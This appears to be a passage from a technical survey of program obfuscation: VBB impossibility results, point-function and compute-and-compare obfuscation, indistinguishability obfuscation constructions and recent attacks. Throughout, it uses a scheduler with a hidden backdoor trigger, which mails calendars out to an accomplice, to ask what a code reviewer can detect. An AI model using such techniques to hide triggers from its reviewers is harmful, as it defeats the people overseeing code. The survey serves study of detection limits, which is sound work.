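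The proofs use auxiliary input to turn possession of a short program into a yes-or-no answer. Bitansky and colleagues use witness encryption, which locks a message so that any solution to a given puzzle opens it, and hides the message if the puzzle has no solution. They encrypt a random bit $b$ so that any sufficiently small circuit with the right outputs on the list opens it. The obfuscated program is such a circuit, so its holder learns $b$. A tester can't tell the real outputs from random ones. If the outputs were random, almost certainly no small circuit would produce them, and the encryption would hide $b$. So the tester can only guess $b$.

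iO implies witness encryption, and it also lets the same paper cover independent auxiliary input. This time the auxiliary input is an obfuscated fingerprinting program, which accepts a circuit, runs it on the list and applies a pseudorandom function $G_s$ to the outputs. The holder of the code feeds it in and gets the fingerprint. If a tester could compute the fingerprint too, it would still succeed when random values $Y$ replaced the outputs on the list. If the key $s$ is then altered so that it no longer determines $G_s(Y)$, the fingerprinting program's function almost certainly stays the same, because no circuit small enough to submit produces $Y$. iO therefore hides the change, and the tester would still compute $G_s(Y)$ from information that doesn't determine it, which is impossible.

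Therefore, if iO exists, no family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy has a VBB obfuscator that withstands auxiliary input. The same impossibility applies to VBB with a universal simulator, because Bitansky and colleagues proved that an obfuscator has one exactly when it withstands auxiliary input. Ordinary VBB requires only that a simulator exist for each attacker. A universal simulator is a single procedure that takes any attacker's program as input and turns its attack on the code into an equally good attack through queries. The impossibility therefore matters to anyone who wants such a procedure, even if no attacker would ever receive the peculiar side information used in the proofs.

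These leaks are still of little use to a reviewer. In the first proof, the code unlocks a message whose contents someone else chose. The message could contain a fact about the program's hidden behavior, but only if whoever locked it already knew that fact. In the second, the reviewer gets a fingerprint of outputs that they could have obtained by running the program.

### Password checks

A point function outputs 1 on a single input $\alpha$ and 0 on all others, like a password checker. To hide $\alpha$, the programmer stores $h = R(\alpha)$ in the program, where $R$ is a one-way function, and the program accepts $x$ if $R(x) = h$.

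It is easiest to see why this works if $R$ is an idealized random function that everyone must query through a shared service. A simulator gives the attacker a random string in place of $h$ and submits each value the attacker asks $R$ about to the real password check. If the check accepts a value, the simulator has found $\alpha$ and returns that random string as $R(\alpha)$. Otherwise, the attacker has seen only random strings unrelated to $\alpha$. Either way, the attacker learns nothing that the simulator couldn't learn by trying the same guesses.

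With real functions, nobody can watch what the attacker computes, and ordinary one-wayness is not enough. A function that outputs the first half of its input unchanged and scrambles the second half may be hard to invert, but it would reveal half the password. Wee's *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (2005) instead uses a very strong one-way permutation and achieves a slightly relaxed version of VBB. Goldwasser and Kalai define this version as letting the simulator differ from the attacker by $1/p(n)$ for any polynomial $p$ chosen in advance, whereas the original definition allows only a negligible difference. General circuits can't be obfuscated even under this relaxed definition. Goldwasser and Kalai also showed that any obfuscator for point functions still works when attackers have independent auxiliary input.

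VBB does not protect a weak password from guessing. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters, and a computer that evaluates $R$ a billion times a second can try them all in three and a half minutes. The definition doesn't count such guessing as a leak because it allows the tester any feasible number of queries, whereas a real login server can lock an account after five failed attempts.

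A reviewer who finds such a check in the scheduler's controller can see what the trigger sets off and test any guess at what it is, but can't find the trigger if it was well chosen.

The designer can hide the response as well. *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* describes a "digital locker", an obfuscated program that reveals a message only to someone who enters the right key. Without the key, learning anything about the message takes as much work as searching for the key. The program $C$ in the impossibility proof, which outputs $\beta$ on input $\alpha$, is a point function of this kind. $C$ can be hidden on its own, and the attack succeeds only because the attacker also has $D$.

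### Compute-and-compare programs

A password check has only one trigger. A designer may want a condition that many inputs satisfy, and may want to hide the condition too. Wichs and Zirdelis (2017), in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, showed how to do this for programs of the form

$$\mathrm{CC}[f, y, z](x) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ \bot & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

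where $f$ can be any efficient computation, $y$ is a secret target, $z$ is a message and $\bot$ means "no output". Goyal, Koppula and Waters independently obtained essentially the same result in 2017 and called it lockable obfuscation.

In the scheduler, $f$ might collect the first letters of the first 40 words of a request, and $y$ might be a string of 40 random letters. An accomplice who knows the letters can write any number of matching requests. Anyone else's request matches with probability $26^{-40}$, or about $2^{-188}$. With a hashed check, the reviewer could see that the program collects first letters, but compute-and-compare obfuscation hides $f$, $y$ and $z$.

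The construction starts by writing each output bit of $f$ as a branching program, a diagram with several levels of points. Starting from one point, the program reads one input bit per level and follows the arrow for 0 or for 1, and the point where it finishes gives the output bit. The obfuscator assigns a matrix $A$ to each point. For each level it publishes two matrices, one for each value of the input bit. On an arrow from a point with matrix $A$ to a point with matrix $A'$, the published matrix $C$ satisfies

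$$A\,C = S A' + E,$$

where $S$ is a secret matrix and $E$ is small random noise. To run the program, a user multiplies the starting matrix by one published matrix per level. The product is

$$D \approx S_1 S_2 \cdots S_L \, A_{\text{end}},$$

where $A_{\text{end}}$ belongs to the point at which the path finishes. The user can't tell from $D$ which point that is, because $D$ looks random if the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard.

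The obfuscator builds one such diagram for each output bit, using the same secrets $S_1, \dots, S_L$ in all of them. It chooses the final matrices at random, except that the ones for the bits of $y$ must add up to zero. The user adds the products from all the diagrams. If $f(x) = y$, the final matrices cancel and leave only small noise. Otherwise, the sum looks random. Further steps extend the method from branching programs of manageable length to all efficient computations.

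The guarantee covers programs drawn at random from a distribution in which $y$ stays unpredictable even to someone who knows $f$ and $z$. The first-letters rule meets this condition easily. But if $f$ returned only the sender's department and the office had 12 departments, a tester would find the trigger in at most 12 tries. The hardness of LWE is a standard assumption. Researchers believe that quantum computers can't solve LWE either, so *A Note on Copy-Protection from Random Oracles* (2022) concludes that the obfuscation also withstands quantum attackers.

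Compute-and-compare programs of this kind are evasive, so any input chosen in advance almost certainly produces no output. Wichs and Zirdelis acknowledge that it may seem strange to preserve the function of a program that appears to do nothing. They answer that people with extra information about $y$ can get the output, while the program is secure against everyone else. This also describes a backdoor, where the designer knows $y$ and the reviewer doesn't.

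The class includes some simple special cases. One tests whether certain input bits have certain values, without revealing which bits matter. Another tests whether $Ax = y$ for a matrix $A$, by applying many linear rules at once and comparing the results with a secret target. A tester who sees the output of a linear rule can reconstruct it in $n + 1$ queries, but if the program outputs only whether all the results match the target, nearly every query returns the same answer and the tester learns almost nothing.

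The definition in *Certified Everlasting Secure Collusion-Resistant Functional Encryption, and More* (2023) still lets the obfuscated code reveal the size of $f$ and the lengths of its input and output. The scheduler as a whole is not a compute-and-compare program, since it has to produce useful output on ordinary requests. If the designer adds an obfuscated block to a readable controller, the reviewer can see the block and follow where its output goes. The method also doesn't extend to all evasive programs. Wichs and Zirdelis cite an earlier proof that some of them can't be obfuscated against attackers with auxiliary input.

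### When reading code beats running it

Barak and colleagues made a conjecture, modeled on Rice's theorem, that later authors call the Black-Box Hypothesis. It concerns semantic properties of circuits, which depend only on the function a circuit computes. If it is true, efficient algorithms that read a circuit's code can decide only the semantic properties that efficient algorithms could also decide by querying the circuit.

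The variant that Barak and colleagues refuted requires correct answers only on a specified set of circuits. Their set contains every circuit that computes the same function as some member of the unobfuscatable family. The task is to decide whether the random string $\gamma$, which the circuit outputs on its secret input $\alpha$, starts with 1. Anyone with the circuit's code can determine this, but someone who can only run the circuit has to guess.

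This is a question about behavior on an untried input, which is the kind of question a reviewer cares about. So, if one-way functions exist, a reviewer with the code can learn things that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. But the reviewer needs a guarantee that the circuit belongs to the family. Otherwise, the circuit might match a member of the family everywhere except on one more hidden input, and the recovery procedure gives no assurance about that input.

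Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, call the original hypothesis, without the restriction to a specified set, "still a major open problem". It is hard to prove because a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 whenever the scheduler would send a calendar outside the office, and a reviewer wants to know whether it ever outputs 1. With queries alone, answering this takes about $2^n$ steps in the worst case. If the hypothesis is true, no efficient algorithm can answer it from the code either.

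A disproof also looks hard. In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) start with whether a circuit outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs, a property that seems unrelated to triggers. Suppose someone could decide this efficiently from code. A method due to Valiant and Vazirani converts any circuit that ever outputs 1 into one that, with reasonable probability, does so on exactly one input, and converts any other circuit into one that never does. Since one is odd and zero is even, the parity test would reveal whether the original circuit had a trigger. Impagliazzo and colleagues extended the argument to many other properties, for which a disproof would give an unexpectedly fast way to tell whether a circuit ever outputs 1. They conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when that problem is easy.

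Chapman and Williams proved versions of the hypothesis for much weaker readers. One result covers readers that are circuits of polynomial size with a constant number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates. Such a reader can't decide, from the code of arbitrary circuits, any semantic property that some circuits have and others lack. The proof starts with one circuit that has the property and one that lacks it. For each string $y$, it constructs a circuit that checks whether $y$ contains an odd number of ones, then behaves like the first circuit if it does and like the second if it doesn't. A reader that could decide the property would therefore compute the parity of $y$, which constant-depth circuits of this size provably can't do. The proof needs no unproven assumption, but it applies to readers too weak even to run the code they inspect, and a human or AI reviewer can do far more.

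### Leaks that don't reveal the trigger

A program can fail VBB completely and still hide its trigger. Suppose a designer attaches a hashed password check, with a separately chosen random password, to one of the leaky signing programs. Anyone with the code can extract the signing key, so the combined program fails VBB. But the password is as safe as before, because an attacker who could find it in the combined program could also find it in the password check alone, by generating a leaky signing program and attaching it. Conversely, the linear rule meets VBB, but every tester can reconstruct it.

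| Class | Result | Assumption | Meaning for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that a tester can learn exactly, such as linear rules | Meet VBB trivially | None | Testing reveals all behavior, provided the reviewer knows that the function belongs to the class |
| Specially built signature schemes, encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions | Resist VBB | Secure schemes of the same kind exist | The code reveals the key, but not necessarily a trigger added elsewhere |
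| Filter functions for NP-complete puzzles, built from pseudorandom functions, encryption or signatures | Resist VBB with independent auxiliary input | None beyond the security of the underlying functions | The code leaks something, but the theorem doesn't help to find triggers |
| All families with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy | Resist VBB with auxiliary input | iO exists; witness encryption is enough if the auxiliary input may be dependent | The code opens a prepared message or yields a fingerprint, neither of which exposes unknown behavior |
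| Point functions, such as password checks | Can be hidden, under a slightly relaxed VBB | A very strong one-way permutation exists | The check and its consequence can be visible, but a well-chosen password can't be found |
| Compute-and-compare programs | Can be hidden, under VBB for randomly drawn programs | LWE is hard and the target is unpredictable | The block's size and connections are visible, but its condition, target and message are not |

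## Indistinguishability obfuscation and its constructions

Unlike the methods for password checks and compute-and-compare programs, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) applies to every circuit, including the whole scheduler. But it guarantees only that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits was obfuscated. Someone who holds the obfuscated code may still learn things that they could not learn from its inputs and outputs alone.

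### The definition

An iO obfuscator receives a circuit and a security parameter $\lambda$, a number that the user can raise to get more security in exchange for larger and slower code. It has to run in polynomial time and preserve the circuit's function. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, define its security with two sequences of polynomial-sized circuits, $C_{0,\lambda}$ and $C_{1,\lambda}$. For every $\lambda$, the two circuits have the same size and the same input and output lengths, and they agree on every input. The obfuscator is secure if, for all such sequences and every efficient algorithm $D$, there is a negligible function $\mu$ such that

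$$\bigl|\Pr[D(iO(1^\lambda, C_{0,\lambda})) = 1] - \Pr[D(iO(1^\lambda, C_{1,\lambda})) = 1]\bigr| \le \mu(\lambda).$$

Suppose a meeting can go ahead if Ana is free and at least one of Ben and Cara is free. Two programmers might write this rule as

$$C_0 = a \wedge (b \vee c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad C_1 = (a \wedge b) \vee (a \wedge c).$$

Both circuits output 1 on the same three of the eight possible inputs. $C_0$ has two gates and $C_1$ has three, so the first programmer adds a gate that doesn't change the output, such as an AND of the result with $a$. The circuits are now the same size, so the definition applies. Someone given both originals and an obfuscated copy of one, chosen by a coin flip, can guess which one was obfuscated with a probability only negligibly above one half.

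### An obfuscator without a time limit

Barak and colleagues observed that iO is easy to achieve if the obfuscator has unlimited running time. It goes through all circuits in a fixed order, smallest first, and returns the first one that computes the same function as the circuit it received. Equivalent circuits produce the same output, so even an attacker with unlimited time can't tell which of them the obfuscator received. The output is never larger than the original circuit, whereas a table of all the circuit's outputs can be. But comparing a single candidate with a circuit that takes 1,000-bit inputs could require running both on $2^{1000}$ inputs.

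This search produces a canonical form, one standard way of writing each function. Jain and colleagues illustrate the problem with canonical forms using the polynomial $(x+y)^{16} - (x-y)^{16}$, whose standard form has eight terms, from $32x^{15}y$ to $32xy^{15}$. For polynomials in many variables, the standard form can be exponentially longer than the original. They describe iO as a "pseudocanonical" form because equivalent circuits produce different results that nobody can efficiently tell apart.

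If P equals NP, an algorithm can efficiently find the first equivalent circuit, so iO exists. Proving iO impossible would therefore also prove that P is not equal to NP. If P equals NP, however, iO would be of little use to a designer with something to hide, because a reviewer could efficiently find any trigger. Hiding triggers requires one-way functions as well as iO. According to Jain and colleagues, iO yields one-way functions under a slightly stronger version of the assumption that P differs from NP.

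### Best-possible obfuscation

In 2007 Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed that an efficient iO obfuscator is also a "best-possible" one. Anything its output leaks also leaks from every other program of a given size that computes the same function.

Suppose an expert could rewrite a circuit $C$ as an equivalent circuit $C'$ that hides some secret. The user pads $C$ with idle gates until it is as large as $C'$ and then obfuscates it. By the definition of iO, the result is indistinguishable from an obfuscation of $C'$. Anyone who holds $C'$ can obfuscate it, so an obfuscation of $C'$ reveals nothing that $C'$ doesn't. The same is therefore true of the obfuscation of the padded $C$.

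The user never has to find $C'$. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* describes a banking program that contains an unencrypted password. If some other program could do the same job without exposing the password, iO will hide it. Similarly, a login program might compare each entry with a password stored in plain text. After padding and iO, it protects the password as well as a hashed check does, if the hash is one-to-one and the two programs are therefore equivalent.

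The guarantee is only comparative, so it offers no protection when every version of a program leaks. Anyone given any version of the unobfuscatable circuits of Barak and colleagues can recover the source code, even after iO. The user must also decide how much padding to add without knowing how large the best version is.

### Programs that differ on a few inputs

iO doesn't hide behavior. If the obfuscated scheduler mails out a calendar in response to some request, a reviewer who tries that request will see it happen. The code may also reveal the circuit's size and the lengths of its inputs and outputs.

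A clean scheduler and one with a backdoor behave differently, so the definition of iO does not apply to them directly, even if they differ on only one request out of $2^{1000}$. In 2014, Elette Boyle, Kai-Min Chung and Rafael Pass proved a result that covers many such pairs. Suppose an efficient procedure draws two equal-sized circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ that differ on at most polynomially many inputs. If an efficient algorithm can distinguish their obfuscations with more than negligible advantage, then another efficient algorithm, given the original code of both circuits, can with more than negligible probability find an input on which they differ. Conversely, anyone who knows such an input can tell the obfuscations apart by running them on it.

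The proof turns the distinguishing algorithm into a search. Suppose the circuits differ only on an input $x^*$. Read inputs as numbers, and for any threshold $t$ define a mixed circuit

$$M_t(x) = \begin{cases} C_1(x) & \text{if } x < t \\ C_0(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The mixed circuit $M_t$ computes the same function as $C_0$ if $t \le x^*$ and the same function as $C_1$ if $t > x^*$. With all the circuits padded to equal size, iO guarantees that the distinguishing algorithm behaves almost identically on an obfuscation of $M_t$ and an obfuscation of whichever circuit $M_t$ is equivalent to. Its answers therefore reveal whether $x^*$ is below $t$, and each new threshold halves the remaining range.

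Suppose an algorithm outputs "backdoored" for 60% of the obfuscations of $C_1$ and 50% of the obfuscations of $C_0$. About 4,000 runs are enough to tell these rates apart reliably, so the search can find a 1,000-bit trigger in 1,000 rounds, or about four million runs in total. If the circuits differ on several inputs, the rate may rise in several smaller steps, but at least one step is large enough to measure as long as the number of differing inputs is polynomial.

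For a reviewer, this theorem matters more than the impossibility of VBB. Let $C_0$ be the clean scheduler, and let $C_1$ be the same scheduler with a hashed trigger check, again using a one-to-one hash. A reviewer given the readable source of both and an obfuscated copy of one would have to find the trigger to tell which one was obfuscated. Readable code would show them the check, but iO hides even its presence, because an obfuscated copy of the clean scheduler, padded to the same size, would look the same.

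The impossibility result for VBB obfuscation covers specially built programs, which a designer who wants to hide a backdoor has no reason to submit, so it doesn't help the reviewer. The theorem of Boyle, Chung and Pass applies to ordinary programs with ordinary hidden checks, and theorems about undetectable backdoors use iO in a related way.

This guarantee doesn't cover every backdoor. An accomplice might want a trigger condition that an enormous number of requests satisfy. In 2014 Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi and Daniel Wichs gave evidence that no obfuscator can extend the guarantee to every pair of programs that differ on many inputs, even hard-to-find ones, if attackers also have side information. Other arguments can still work for particular conditions of this kind.

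### Candidates from multilinear maps

For more than a decade after Barak and colleagues defined iO, nobody had a plausible way to build it. Garg, Gentry, Halevi, Mariana Raykova, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters proposed the first candidate in 2013. They wrote a shallow circuit as a sequence of steps, each with two matrices, one for each value of an input bit. To run the program, the user multiplies the matrices that match the input and reads the output from the product. The obfuscator inserts random matrices and their inverses between neighboring steps, which cancel if the user multiplies everything in the right order. A further layer of encryption extends the method from shallow circuits to all circuits.

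The scrambled matrices alone aren't secure, so the obfuscator also encodes their entries with a multilinear map. The map lets anyone add and multiply the hidden numbers, up to a maximum number of factors called its degree, and then learn only whether the result is zero. Cryptographers already had secure maps of degree 2, but the 2013 candidate needed a degree that grows with the length of the program.

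The test for zero in the proposed multilinear maps revealed too much. Each encoding contained random noise, and a successful test gave the attacker a number that depended on that noise and on the map's secrets. With enough of these numbers, an attacker could set up equations and solve for the secrets. Cryptographers proposed repairs and new maps, but new attacks followed. Jain and colleagues add that many constructions had no proof from any simple assumption, and that others relied on assumptions invented just for the proof.

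*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Ring Key-Homomorphic Weak PRFs* (Montgomery and Patranabis, 2025) builds iO from pseudorandom functions with an unusual property. Given a function's outputs on one input under two different keys, anyone can compute the output under the sum or the product of the keys. The paper shows how to obtain suitable functions from a multilinear map that Ma and Zhandry presented in 2018. Montgomery and Patranabis knew of no successful attack on this map, but that is weak evidence of security because so many similar maps have been broken.

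Other researchers tried to build iO from maps of lower degree. According to Quanta Magazine, Huijia Lin found a way in 2016 to use maps of degree 30, and within a few years she and others had brought this down to 3. This didn't help, because the known maps of degree 3 had the same weaknesses as those of higher degree. The researchers then looked for a compromise between degrees 2 and 3, making some of the numbers public and limiting the degree to 2 only in the hidden ones. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) completed this approach in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, which gave the first construction of iO that needed no newly invented assumption.

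### From functional encryption to obfuscated programs

The construction uses functional encryption, which lets the owner of a master key issue a separate key for each function. Someone with the key for $f$ who receives an encryption of $m$ learns $f(m)$ and nothing else about $m$. For example, if $m$ is a person's calendar, a key might reveal only whether that person is free at three o'clock.

In 2015 Prabhanjan Ananth and Abhishek Jain, and separately Nir Bitansky and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, showed how to turn functional encryption into iO. The obfuscated program consists of a series of function keys and one ciphertext, which contains the circuit $C$ and an empty string. Each key except the last opens a ciphertext that contains $C$ and a string $p$, and produces two new ciphertexts, one with $C$ and $p0$ and the other with $C$ and $p1$. To run the program on the input 101, the user keeps the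 ciphertext for 1, then the one for 10, then the one for 101. The last key opens this ciphertext and outputs $C(101)$ without ever showing the user $C$.

This works only if the encryption is compact, which means that the time needed to encrypt a message grows much more slowly than the running time of the functions that keys will later apply to it. Each key has to produce two ciphertexts for the next key. If producing one ciphertext took as long as running the next key's function, the running time would at least double at every level, and 1,000 levels would multiply it by at least $2^{1000}$.

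The security proof replaces $C_0$ with $C_1$ one input at a time, which takes about $2^n$ steps for $n$-bit inputs. Each step can add a small error, so the underlying encryption must keep an attacker's advantage well below $2^{-n}$. The construction therefore needs subexponential security, meaning that for some constant $c > 0$ and security parameter $\lambda$, attackers running in time $2^{\lambda^c}$ have an advantage of at most $2^{-\lambda^c}$. Setting $\lambda = n^{2/c}$ gives an advantage of at most $2^{-n^2}$, so the total error over $2^n$ steps stays tiny. With only polynomial security, Jain and colleagues get functional encryption but not iO.

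Earlier work had shown that an obfuscator that compresses only slightly can be turned into an efficient one by repeating the compression, using functional encryption. Jain and colleagues start from such an obfuscator in their 2022 survey. For a circuit with $n$ input bits, it may take about $2^n$ steps, but its output must be slightly shorter than the full table of the circuit's outputs, with a size of $2^{n(1-\varepsilon)}$ times a polynomial in the circuit's size. For a 20-bit input, the table has 1,048,576 rows. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the exponential part of the size falls to 262,144.

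The remaining task is to build a ciphertext, somewhat shorter than the table, from which anyone can compute the table but nothing else about $C$.

### Making every output bit simple

A table entry $C(x)$ can depend on the circuit $C$ in complicated ways. Jain and colleagues therefore replace each entry with a randomized encoding, a scrambled record of the computation from which anyone can recover $C(x)$ but learn nothing more about $C$. Each bit of the record depends on only a constant number of bits of the circuit and of the random string used to scramble it.

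Each of the $2^n$ records needs fresh random bits. Storing them all would take at least as much room as the table, so the obfuscator stores a shorter random seed and expands it with a pseudorandom generator, whose output nobody can efficiently distinguish from random bits. To keep the computation simple, the construction uses a local generator, in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.

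### Pairings and quadratic expressions

The ciphertext hides the seed with a pairing, the secure degree-2 map. A pairing uses three groups of prime order $p$ with generators $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_T$. A hidden number $x$ appears as $g_1^x$ or $g_2^x$, from which nobody should be able to compute $x$ if it is random. Multiplying two encodings in the same group adds the hidden numbers. The pairing $e$ multiplies them:

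$$e(g_1^x, g_2^y) = g_T^{xy}.$$

The pairing's output is in the third group, which has no pairing of its own, so a user can multiply only once. Someone with encodings of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ can get an encoding of $x_1x_2 + 4x_3$, but not one of $x_1x_2x_3$. If the final result is a single bit, the user can read it by comparing its encoding with $g_T^0$ and $g_T^1$.

Suitable local generators need each output bit to depend on at least five seed bits, so in general their formulas have terms with up to five factors. A pairing can't evaluate these formulas on a fully hidden seed. Jain and colleagues solved this with a structured-seed generator, whose seed has a public part and a secret part. The formula for each output bit has to be quadratic in the secret part, but it can have any constant degree in the public part because the user computes with those numbers directly.

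They start with an ordinary seed $\sigma$ of $n$ bits and publish a random matrix $A$ together with

$$b = sA + e + \sigma \pmod p.$$

Here $s$ is a short secret list of random numbers, and $e$ is a list of errors, most of which are zero. If nobody can distinguish $sA + e$ from random numbers, $b$ reveals nothing about $\sigma$. Rearranging the equation gives $b - sA = \sigma + e$, so the generator can run on $b - sA$, which matches the seed $\sigma$ in most positions.

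If the generator's formulas have degree 5, each output is now a formula of degree 5 in $s$. The obfuscator therefore puts every product of up to three entries of $s$ into the secret part as a number in its own right. A term with five factors is then a product of just two secret numbers:

$$s_1s_2s_3s_4s_5 = (s_1s_2s_3)(s_4s_5).$$

The list of products has to stay short, which limits the length of $s$. For a seed of a million bits, $s$ can have about 100 entries, which give $100^3$, or a million, products of three entries.

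### Correcting the errors without revealing them

The errors in $e$ make some of the generator's outputs wrong. The obfuscator can't publish a list of the wrong outputs, because the list would help an attacker find the nonzero entries of $e$ and recover $\sigma$. It also can't store a separate correction for every output, because the seed would then be as long as the output.

Jain and colleagues compress the corrections instead. They divide the outputs into blocks and arrange the corrections for each block in a square matrix. Suppose a block has 10,000 outputs, of which at most five are wrong. Its corrections form a 100-by-100 matrix $M$ with at most five nonzero entries, and such a matrix always has the form

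$$M = UV,$$

where $U$ has 100 rows and 5 columns and $V$ has 5 rows and 100 columns. The two factors together contain 1,000 numbers instead of 10,000. Each entry of $M$ is a sum of five products, with one factor from $U$ and one from $V$, so it is quadratic in the secret part.

The user adds the matching entry of $UV$ to every output, including the correct ones, for which the entry is zero. The formula is the same wherever the errors fall, so it doesn't reveal their positions. In the rare case that a block contains too many errors, the obfuscator replaces the whole seed with zeros. With the corrected generator, a pairing can evaluate every record in the table, and the construction through functional encryption then yields iO.

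### The four assumptions

The 2020 construction is secure if all four of these problems are hard in the subexponential sense.

| Assumption | What no efficient attacker can do | Known to fail against quantum computers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings (SXDH) | Given $g^x$ and $g^y$ in either of the first two groups, distinguish $g^{xy}$ from a random element | Yes |
| Learning with errors (LWE) | Distinguish random numbers from the results of linear equations with a secret solution when nearly every result is slightly off | No |
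| Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields | Do the same when most results are exact but a small fraction are replaced with random numbers | No |
| Local generators | Distinguish random bits from the output of some generator that stretches $n$ bits to $n^{1+\tau}$, for a constant $\tau > 0$, with each output bit depending on a constant number of seed bits | No |

All four assumptions predate the construction, and cryptographers had already used them for other purposes. LPN is the least studied, according to Quanta Magazine, though the related problem of decoding random linear codes goes back to the 1950s. The list $sA + e$ that hides the seed is an instance of LPN. If $s$ has $\ell$ entries and a fraction $1/\ell^{\delta}$ of the results contain errors, all known attacks take at least about $2^{\ell^{1-\delta}}$ steps.

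Jain, Lin and Sahai soon found a construction that doesn't need LWE. It uses LPN, local generators and a slightly different pairing assumption, which is that an attacker who sees $g^x$, $g^y$, $g^{xr}$ and $g^{ys}$ can't tell $g^{r+s}$ from a random element. In 2024 Seyoon Ragavan, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan replaced the assumption about local generators with a second variant of LPN, in which each equation involves only a few unknowns, but their construction still uses pairings.

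Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for subexponential security. Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, obfuscate programs that accept inputs of any length, using polynomially secure iO for circuits and other standard assumptions. Previous methods needed subexponentially secure iO. The guarantee covers pairs of programs whose equivalence can be proved in Cook's theory PV, a formal system. This makes iO easier to use but doesn't build iO for circuits from polynomial assumptions.

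### The attacks of 2026

When the 2020 construction appeared, the cryptographer Yuval Ishai told Quanta Magazine that its assumptions would hold "barring a really surprising development". AI systems produced surprising results on several related problems in 2026, but none of the published ones contradicts those assumptions.

The most relevant result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of finding values for $n$ true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c > 0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without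 human input, and the result has a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean. OpenAI announced a similar result for conditions with any constant number of variables.

Recovering the seed of a local generator is a problem of this type, because each known output bit gives a condition on a few seed bits. The new algorithms therefore recover seeds in fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps for every constant $c > 0$, once $n$ is large enough. But iO only needs these problems to take $2^{n^c}$ steps for some $c > 0$, which may be far below 1.

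Running times called "subexponential" can differ greatly. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from $n+o(n)$ Samples*, solves certain versions of LWE in time $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$. For $n$ equal to a million, the exponent is about 381,000, ignoring constant factors. The assumption that LWE takes at least $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps requires an exponent of only 1,000, so Hu's algorithm is much too slow to contradict it. To refute every assumption of the form $2^{n^c}$ with constant $c>0$, an attack's exponent would have to grow more slowly than every fixed positive power of $n$.

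The new 3-SAT algorithms make no practical difference either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the better version of its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

The refutation also led to new attacks on elliptic curves, which supply the groups for pairings. kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that researchers in Bochum published a subexponential algorithm in late October that recovers $x$ from $g^x$ on elliptic curves. This was new for ordinary curves, but cryptographers already knew much faster attacks on curves with pairings, because an attacker can use the pairing to move the problem into a finite field. The running time of the best method there has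 an exponent that grows roughly with the cube root of the field's size in bits. Users of pairings therefore already choose larger groups, and the pairing assumption allows for attacks of this speed.

On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, as Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*. Tornado Cash's proofs use pairings, but so do the signatures that secure the Ethereum blockchain, which the Foundation described as safe. The warning is therefore not evidence of a general break of pairings. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement from the day before names no algorithms, so nobody can match it to any of the assumptions.

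### Quantum computers and lattices

A large quantum computer would break the construction of Jain, Lin and Sahai in polynomial time by recovering $x$ from $g^x$. A reviewer who keeps a copy of the obfuscated code could attack it once such a machine exists. Cryptographers would like to replace pairings with lattice problems such as LWE, which have no known efficient quantum attack.

The main difficulty is decryption. With fully homomorphic encryption, a designer can publish an encrypted circuit, and anyone can compute an encryption of its output on any input. But the user has to read that output, and the key that decrypts it would decrypt the circuit too. The obfuscated program has to provide a way to decrypt genuine outputs and nothing else. Many lattice-based candidates do this by publishing extra information that depends on the secret noise, and their security rests on a new assumption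 that this information is harmless.

Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that all current lattice-based candidates for indistinguishability obfuscation rely on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which have failed. Diamond iO, a candidate that Vitalik describes, runs the encrypted computation inside another encryption scheme that opens only correctly computed results. It is much faster than earlier designs but still too slow to use, and he calls its assumptions "braver" and less tested. In a July 2026 interview reported by lakshmic5 (2026) in *A Decade in Cryptography Research*, Ishai said that "the jury's still out" on obfuscation that withstands quantum computers. He was fairly confident that it exists, but nobody had derived it from good assumptions.

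Branco and colleagues proved that one can build iO for all circuits, secure against quantum attackers, from an obfuscator for pseudorandom functions, assuming LWE is subexponentially hard for quantum computers. The obfuscator needs only to achieve, with subexponential security, a version of iO they call average-case. Cryptographers who want post-quantum iO can therefore concentrate on this one class of functions. The earlier theorem that pseudorandom functions resist VBB obfuscation when attackers have auxiliary input doesn't rule out such an obfuscator, because iO is a weaker goal.

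They also built the slightly compressing kind of obfuscator from LWE alone, but in an idealized model that treats one particular pseudorandom function as if users could only query it. They proved it secure only against classical attackers. No real function behaves exactly like the idealized one, so the result is more a reason for optimism than a finished construction.

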